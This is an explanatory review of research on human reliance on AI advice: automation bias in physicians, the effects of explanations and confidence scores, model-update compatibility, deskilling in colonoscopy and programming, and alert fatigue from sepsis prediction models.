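Most participants in these experiments were laypeople, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested 223 physicians in two experiments with an invented disease and drug. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the classification was meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

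| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug, both groups | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug, both groups | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
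| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians often withheld a useful drug from patients whom the AI had called less sensitive. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and concluded that it worked, especially for those patients.

The physicians' own choices made the error harder to see. They gave the drug to a larger share of the "highly sensitive" patients, so at the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of those patients would recover, compared with only 48% of the others. The AI would therefore seem right to a physician who compared the two groups. To detect the error, the physician had to compare the groups separately among treated and untreated patients, but the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

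In Berger, Burton and colleagues' reanalysis, teams did better in experiments where participants got feedback. The physicians got feedback after every patient and still did not detect the error. Feedback may therefore help only when people also see what would have happened if they had rejected the advice.

These results may not apply directly to hospitals. The disease did not exist, so the physicians had no medical knowledge of it to draw on, and Vinas and colleagues told them nothing about how the AI had been tested. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to, so deferring to the AI at first may have been sensible. That habit is a less convincing explanation for their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments show that the physicians failed to notice a bad classification. But because there was no group without the AI's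 labels, they don't show how well the physicians would have judged the drug on their own.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students diagnosed invented tissue samples. A warning that the AI could be wrong made students less likely to pick up its bias.

### Explanations

Having the AI explain its advice is the most common proposal for helping people catch errors, but an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone catch one. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will make them right more often. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, therefore argue that researchers should report separately how people respond to correct and to wrong advice. The distinction matters because people who have only become more likely to agree with the AI will do worse as soon as it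 does.

In the used-car experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points. People who saw them followed 74.6% of the correct advice and overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 69.9% and 40.0% for people who didn't. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the explanations affected responses to correct and wrong advice differently.

They also tried showing people two further verdicts from the AI, one from the photographs and one from the car's specifications. When these agreed, people followed more of the correct advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The advice was right 75% of the time in both cases. Both verdicts came from the same model, but people seem to have treated them as independent confirmation, much as the radiologists in the previous section did with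 the AI's reading of an X-ray.

Other experiments have had similar results, with some exceptions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted more useful corrections than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. But the people who saw examples were also worse at resisting harmful corrections than people who saw no explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which answers were right.

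An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, with 200 participants, had a better result. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations led people to accept more useful corrections and had no significant effect on how many harmful ones they rejected. Taken at face value, this means explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, although an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate increase in over-reliance.

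In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance properly, most of them with novices. They judged the effect of explanations and other interventions to be positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared 16 versions of explained advice with unexplained advice and found that explanations did not consistently help people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations did not make expert dermatologists more accurate either.

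Explanations probably help most when they make an answer easy to check. Explaining how the AI reached its answer is of little use to someone who can't check the answer. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, suggestions worked well on questions about long stories, where they gave people something specific to look for in the text. On tedious problems, where checking a suggestion meant solving the problem from scratch, participants often accepted a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

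### Confidence scores

An AI can also report how confident it is, so that people know when to be careful. This improves discrimination only if the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which calibration does not guarantee. An AI that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but people cannot use its score to tell which answers to reject.

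Real systems can come close to this. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, the model's confidence predicted whether its answer was correct no better than chance (AUC of about 0.5). Across all the tasks, a program that used confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the majority answer of several people scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The gain was also limited because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect selection could have added no more than 8.9 percentage points.

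When an AI's confidence scores are informative, people can learn to use them. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) saw only an AI's stated confidence and predicted whether its answer was correct. With repeated feedback, they learned to correct for scores that were systematically too high or too low. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier medical research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI that reported its confidence than with one that did not. But in the paper's own question-answering experiment, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. A useful score can therefore help people tell right advice from wrong, but they may need practice before they respond to it.

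### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. This protects them from automation bias because they have to think about the case on their own. Designers call such measures *cognitive forcing*, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance.

People who answer before seeing the advice may cling to their first answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence in the first answer reduced the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. This is reasonable if confident people are usually right, but otherwise it is under-reliance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found that people accepted only 34% of useful corrections and 20% of harmful ones, which is also consistent with people defending their first answers. Answering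 first may therefore reduce over-reliance mainly by making people accept less advice, whether right or wrong. That would improve decisions when the AI is weak but worsen them when it is strong.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method using the answers that people in the ten datasets had given without advice. It was more accurate than ordinary advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

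The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Their discrimination was therefore about 0.48, barely better than the 0.43 of people who received advice. Most of the gain came from accepting more of the AI's answers, which helped because the AI was right 77% of the time. The method requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

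### When a more accurate version makes the team worse

People who work with the same AI for long enough can learn where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that updating the AI can make this knowledge harmful. In the study's game, players decide whether boxes are defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. A player who accepts correct advice earns 4 cents, and one who accepts wrong advice loses 16. The player can also pay for a guaranteed correct answer, but then earns nothing.

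Marvin starts out 80% accurate, so a player who always accepts its advice breaks even on average. But its errors follow a rule. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. A player who works out the rule can reject the advice on blue squares and earn an average of 3.2 cents per box.

Suppose an update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Marvin is now right about blue squares but wrong about 15% of the boxes, all of which it used to get right. A player who keeps to the old rule rejects good advice on the blue squares and accepts all of the bad advice. They earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per box, while a newcomer who accepted everything would earn 1 cent. In the break-even condition, the update has lowered p and raised q. This is one realistic way to become worse than chance at choosing which advice to accept.

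In the experiment, the update came after 75 of 150 rounds. Players whose new version made new kinds of errors did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again. Players whose update only removed errors did better. Both updates made the pattern equally complicated, so added complexity does not explain the difference. Players could not use any skill of their own at the task, but a doctor who can examine the patient might notice the new errors sooner.

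Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining causes the problem. Their *compatibility score* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained two types of model to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always raised the AUC, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

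Developers can reduce the damage by adding a penalty to the training objective for each error that the old version did not make. A small penalty made the new models noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a large one removed much of the accuracy gained from the update. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adjusted the penalty to the cases that each user had seen, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by far more for some users.

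## Reduced effort and lost skill

The third premise is that people contribute the same effort and skill as they did before they had AI advice. A person may put less effort into a case because the AI has already suggested an answer. Over time, the person may also lose skill and do worse on later cases even when trying hard. Recovering that skill takes practice, whereas a person who has only stopped trying can start again at once.

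### Why a better AI can make a worse team

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) models a recruiter who has to accept or reject a candidate. The candidate is either suitable or not, and the model has four steps:

1. The AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Suitable candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1) and unsuitable candidates' scores follow a·(1 − s)^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score is worthless, because every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate. As a grows, suitable candidates' scores move towards 1 and unsuitable candidates' scores towards 0.
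2. The recruiter works out the probability P that the candidate is suitable. If p is the share of suitable candidates, Bayes' rule gives P = p·s^(a−1) / (p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)).
3. The recruiter either goes along with the score or checks the application. Checking always reveals the right answer but costs C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1.
4. Checking is worth its cost only if P lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter checks whenever the score leaves a probability between 10% and 90%.

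With a more precise AI, the recruiter is unsure less often and checks fewer applications. Each unchecked decision is less likely to be wrong, but there are more of them, so the total number of errors can rise.

The table shows this for C = 0.1 when half of the candidates are suitable. The AI's own error rate is then 2^(−a), and the team's is t^a, where t is the score at which P equals C. The last column counts 1 for each correct decision and subtracts 0.1 for each check.

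| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications checked | Team's errors per 1,000 | Value to the recruiter per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 0 | 900 |
| 75% | 80% | 10 | 910 |
| 85% | 49% | 16 | 935 |
| 95% | 16% | 9 | 975 |
| 99% | 3% | 2 | 995 |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% adds six errors per 1,000 applications but saves the recruiter about 310 checks. The recruiter acts as if avoiding one error is worth ten checks, so they are still better off with the better AI. The employer is worse off only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 50 checks to it. Reduced effort is therefore an incentive problem in this model. The recruiter chooses sensibly given how they weigh errors against checks, but the employer may weigh them differently.

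For simplicity, Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter who checks is always right. As a result, every team in the table does better than the AI alone, but no team with a useful AI does as well as an unaided recruiter who checks everything. If checking improved accuracy without guaranteeing a right answer, team accuracy would follow a J-shaped curve instead of a U-shaped one, falling at first and then rising above its starting point as the AI got better. The assumption also produces the paper's result that people who underestimate the AI never make worse decisions. In real experiments, however, people lose a lot of accuracy by rejecting correct advice, as the previous section showed.

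### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check each decision against that person's mathematics score.

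He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% or about 85% of the time, or a near-perfect one that reported the right answer. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They judged four résumés alone and eight with the AI, learning each time whether they were right, and then judged 32 without feedback. The results cover those last 32 résumés and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

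The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10, including confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The evidence that the worse AI made a better team is weak. The two groups of recruiters using imperfect AIs differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, well within chance (p of about 0.5). They differed more clearly on the ten-point score, which also rewards recruiters for being confident when right and unsure when wrong, though that result is borderline (p of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The groups may differ more in their confidence than in their choices. HBS AI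 Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article about the experiment, calls the results "clear and striking", but that is true only of the time recruiters spent.

Even the time results don't quite show that the more accurate AI made recruiters put in less effort. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters without an AI, while those with the 75% accurate AI spent 50% longer. The recruiters with the 75% accurate AI didn't click on significantly more sections of the résumé, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the AI's suggestion.

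The experiment also found no loss in accuracy compared with working without AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI were correct 3.1 percentage points more often than recruiters without one. The gain with the 85% AI was 2.1 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI scored 74%, but they would have scored about 85% if they had accepted all its recommendations. Too much trust therefore did not cause the loss. These recruiters overrode about a quarter of the AI's recommendations, without spending any more time on the résumés than unaided recruiters did. Even recruiters with the near-perfect AI overrode 15% of its recommendations, nearly all of which were correct.

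The 53% in the table is oddly low, because recruiters who completely ignored the 75%-accurate AI would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time if their errors were independent of the AI's. Either the recruiters deliberately disagreed with it, or the figure measures something other than simple agreement.

More experienced recruiters gained less from the near-perfect AI than others (10.9 points compared with 16.8), apparently because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgement. They seemed to gain more from the 75% AI, but the groups were small because the 162 people were divided by both experience and type of AI.

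### When less effort is sensible

An employer might reasonably prefer the 85% AI. At the speeds in the experiment, a recruiter using it could review about 190 résumés in an hour and judge about 140 correctly. With the 75% AI, the recruiter could review about 120 and judge 90 correctly, which is a slightly higher share. If the recruiter spends the time saved by the 85% AI interviewing candidates, hiring may improve despite the slightly less accurate screening.

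Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues make a similar argument about colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, in a letter to a medical journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). AI can mark possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall) on the screen. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame could concentrate on bringing the whole wall into view and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this *skill reallocation* and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong.

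It is uncertain whether doctors redirect their effort this way. In an accompanying letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less and mistook normal tissue for polyps more often when they used the AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will look for the AI's marks instead of for polyps. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, and current systems do not warn doctors when they have left part of the bowel unexamined. Reducing effort is safer when the AI does the whole task than when it does one part and the person neglects the rest.

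### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence of lost skill also comes from colonoscopy. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared the doctors' examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations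 at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

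The table also shows a problem with measuring losses against the unaided person. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Someone who saw only the second period would miss this and conclude that the AI raised detection by 2.9 points. If using an AI makes people worse at working without it, a trial among its regular users will exaggerate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy.

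The same figures also fit a simpler explanation, that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which would lower both rates. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. More than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for the examination.

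The doctors may also have hurried because they were doing more examinations. The study cannot rule this out because it has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest rate before the AI (39.7%) had the largest fall (12.1 percentage points). The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance.

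*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds the objection that other measures did not clearly get worse. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. This makes a general loss of skill less likely, but less attentive doctors might miss small growths and still notice the more serious ones. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for controlled trials.

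A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
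| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. This is reassuring but not conclusive. The data for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

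The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. If so, it may be better described as reduced effort than as lost skill, since doctors who expect the AI's help on most days may search less carefully on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues similarly write that such doctors may become less motivated and less focused. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that the Polish doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years.

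*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but doctors can improve over that time for many other reasons. The evidence so far justifies testing for deskilling in medicine, but does not establish that AI causes it.

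Outside medicine, people do forget tasks that a machine has done for long enough. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

### Never learning the skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines *deskilling* as the loss of a skill that a person once had. A beginner who leaves the work to an AI may never acquire the skill. This failure to learn is harder to notice than deskilling, because the beginner has no earlier record of good work to compare with. It is also easier to study, because learning can take place within an hour-long experiment.

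Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others, a fairly large difference (0.74 standard deviations). The assistant users did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. They completed the tasks in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

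Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Minutes | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code | 19.5 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 | 68% |
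| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 | 86% |

People who made an effort to understand the code learned about as much as people without the assistant, or more. But the six groups contain only 26 people in total, and they chose how to use the assistant. More capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway.

A larger set of experiments shows how much such choices can mislead. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked adults to solve a series of fraction problems and gave some of the participants access to GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the others. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer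 than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This left more weak participants in the AI group than in the other group.

The second experiment fixed the flaw by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The difference shrank to 71% for people who had used the AI against 77% for those who hadn't, which was still statistically significant. The AI users also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

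Most of the loss was among the 61% who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76%. Those who had access to the AI but did not use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that had no access. Neither of these last two groups used the AI, so the people who chose not to use it must have been more able or more motivated, even though the short test beforehand did not detect this. The same difference probably explains some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

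Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that a short period with an AI can reduce later performance, but it does not establish that these adults forgot how to work with fractions in 15 minutes. The group without the AI had just practised on 11 problems, while many of the others had copied answers. Pay also did not depend on correct answers, so people who had become used to getting help had little reason to try hard without it.

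Other studies find the same pattern over longer periods and in other tasks. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted learned less, and the difference persisted weeks after the training. The students knew that overusing the help was bad for them but still asked for it when a position was difficult. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it was made cheaper, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

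The results depend heavily on the form of help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that assistants that guide learners with questions instead of giving answers can prevent the loss, though they have not been shown to teach more than working without AI. Help that leaves the person doing the main work may even be useful. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who trained conventionally. That study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

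Long-term effects on working professionals remain largely unknown. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. The elite programmers may use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it, or they may improve under any conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can observe how millions of people use AI but not what those people could do without it, while experiments can measure learning only on a small scale.

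### When missing skill matters

A person who has lost a skill, or never learned it, may still perform well with the AI's help. Few employers would object if programmers forgot the details of a library that an assistant always gets right. The missing skill matters if the AI is unavailable, if it fails, or if someone has to check its work.

The harm from lost skill depends on how often the AI is unavailable. Suppose an AI raises doctors' detection rate by 5 percentage points when it is on, but relying on it lowers their rate by 6 points when it is off. Patients are still better off on average unless the AI is off for more than about 45% of examinations. They would benefit at a hospital that uses it almost every day, but not at one that can afford it in only one of its three examination rooms. Even where the average improves, a regional outage could be serious because every hospital would need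 the missing skill on the same day.

People need to be able to check the AI's work even when it is working normally. A programmer who can't find errors in code can't tell when the assistant has made one, and finding errors was the skill Shen and Tamkin's participants lost most. This links lost skill to over-reliance, since people who have not learned to do a task have less basis for rejecting wrong advice. A firm that tests its staff only while they are using the AI may not notice the lost skill until the AI makes an unusual mistake.

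Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals separately measure doctors' performance with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. If the AI helps patients, practising without it on real patients deprives them of that help. Simulated cases avoid this problem, but doctors may search more carefully in a simulation than on an ordinary working day, so good results would show that they still have the skill, but not that they use it in everyday work.

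## Too many alerts

The fourth premise is that people have enough attention for the advice, and that reading it does not crowd out more important work. One way this fails is *alert fatigue*, where people respond less and less to alerts because they get so many, most of them unhelpful. Dismissing an alert can also be the right decision, as when a doctor is reminded to vaccinate a patient who got the vaccine at a pharmacy last week. With alert fatigue, people start to miss the correct alerts too.

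### Why a good model gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, and 2% of them, or 20, will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 16 of the 20. It also flags 10% of the other 980 patients, which is 98 people. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct. The model's *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 14%, or about one in seven. In general,

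positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have or will develop the condition.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
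| 2% | 100% | 90% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 2% | 80% | 98% | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

The model in the first row is good. Its AUC would be about 0.93 if the scores of sick and healthy patients followed bell curves of equal width. Most of its alerts are false because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1. Catching every case would barely reduce the share of alerts that are false, but using the model only on patients at higher risk would reduce it greatly.

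An alert that is right one time in seven can still be worth having, since a flagged patient is seven times as likely as the average patient to develop sepsis. But if each check takes five minutes, staff spend nine and a half hours on the 114 alerts, or about 36 minutes for each case they find. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on what else they would be doing.

### The Epic sepsis models

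The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. At the usual threshold, the model caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which one of the researchers calls imprecise in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

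Epic has since replaced the model behind that result. The second version, from 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, using the threshold that caught 60% of cases in each system.

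| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version is clearly better, but at least three in four of its alerts are still false. Its highest AUC, 0.92, was at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 1.8% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. Even there, four in five alerts were false. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version and 95 were using the second.

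These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays high can set off the same alert repeatedly. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 14.5% of the patients flagged by the second version developed sepsis, but there were 24 false alerts for every true one, meaning only about 4% of individual alerts were correct.

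Some of those false alerts are for patients who develop sepsis later in their stay. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it at any point in the stay. Hospitals can silence the model for eight hours after each alert, which greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. A hospital can count the alerts in advance by running the model without showing its output to staff.

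Some correct alerts also give staff no new information. The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so it could warn doctors about an infection they were already treating. Wong and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only the scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics or a test for sepsis. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order, depending on the health system, so many of them gave doctors new information.

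The study's definition of sepsis may also undercount the most useful alerts. It includes only patients who eventually got antibiotics and a test for infection. If the model flagged a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed, that alert would count as a false alarm.

### How often staff act on alerts

Clinicians dismiss most alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review which found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. The 2017 study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. As a group, they accepted less than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

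An override rate alone can't show whether staff are ignoring alerts that matter. Many overrides are correct because clinicians know things not in the record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff said poor alerts caused them little fatigue because they had never relied on the alerts.

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received different numbers of alerts. They found that with each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode 88% of the repeats.

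The 30% figure is close to what we would expect if clinicians had time for a fixed number of reminders per visit. If a clinician went from the median of 3.2 reminders to 4.2 and accepted the same number as before, the share accepted would fall by 24%, which is within the confidence interval. Extra reminders may therefore mostly displace others. That does no harm if clinicians choose the most important ones, but we can't tell from the study whether they did.

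Ancker and colleagues also tested two other explanations. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, so total workload did not seem to matter. Clinicians also did not gradually stop noticing new reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of the six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably already been vaccinated. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and in an earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

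This was an observational study, and clinicians who get many reminders may differ from others in ways that the analysis did not capture. Ancker and colleagues cite two studies that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but they also cite more direct evidence of alert fatigue. In a review of patient records, experts identified drug-interaction warnings that staff had wrongly overridden. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

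### The cost to other alerts and other patients

If staff attention is limited, a new alert can do harm overall even if it has only good effects on the patients it flags. Suppose a ward's existing alerts correctly identify 60 patients a month, and staff act on half of those alerts, helping 30 patients. The ward then adds the sepsis model from the first example, with its 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. If the extra alerts reduce the response to correct alerts from 50% to 35%, staff will act on about 27 of the 76 correct alerts, and the ward will help about three fewer patients a month than before. An evaluation of the sepsis model alone would show that it helped about six patients, but not that the ward helped fewer overall.

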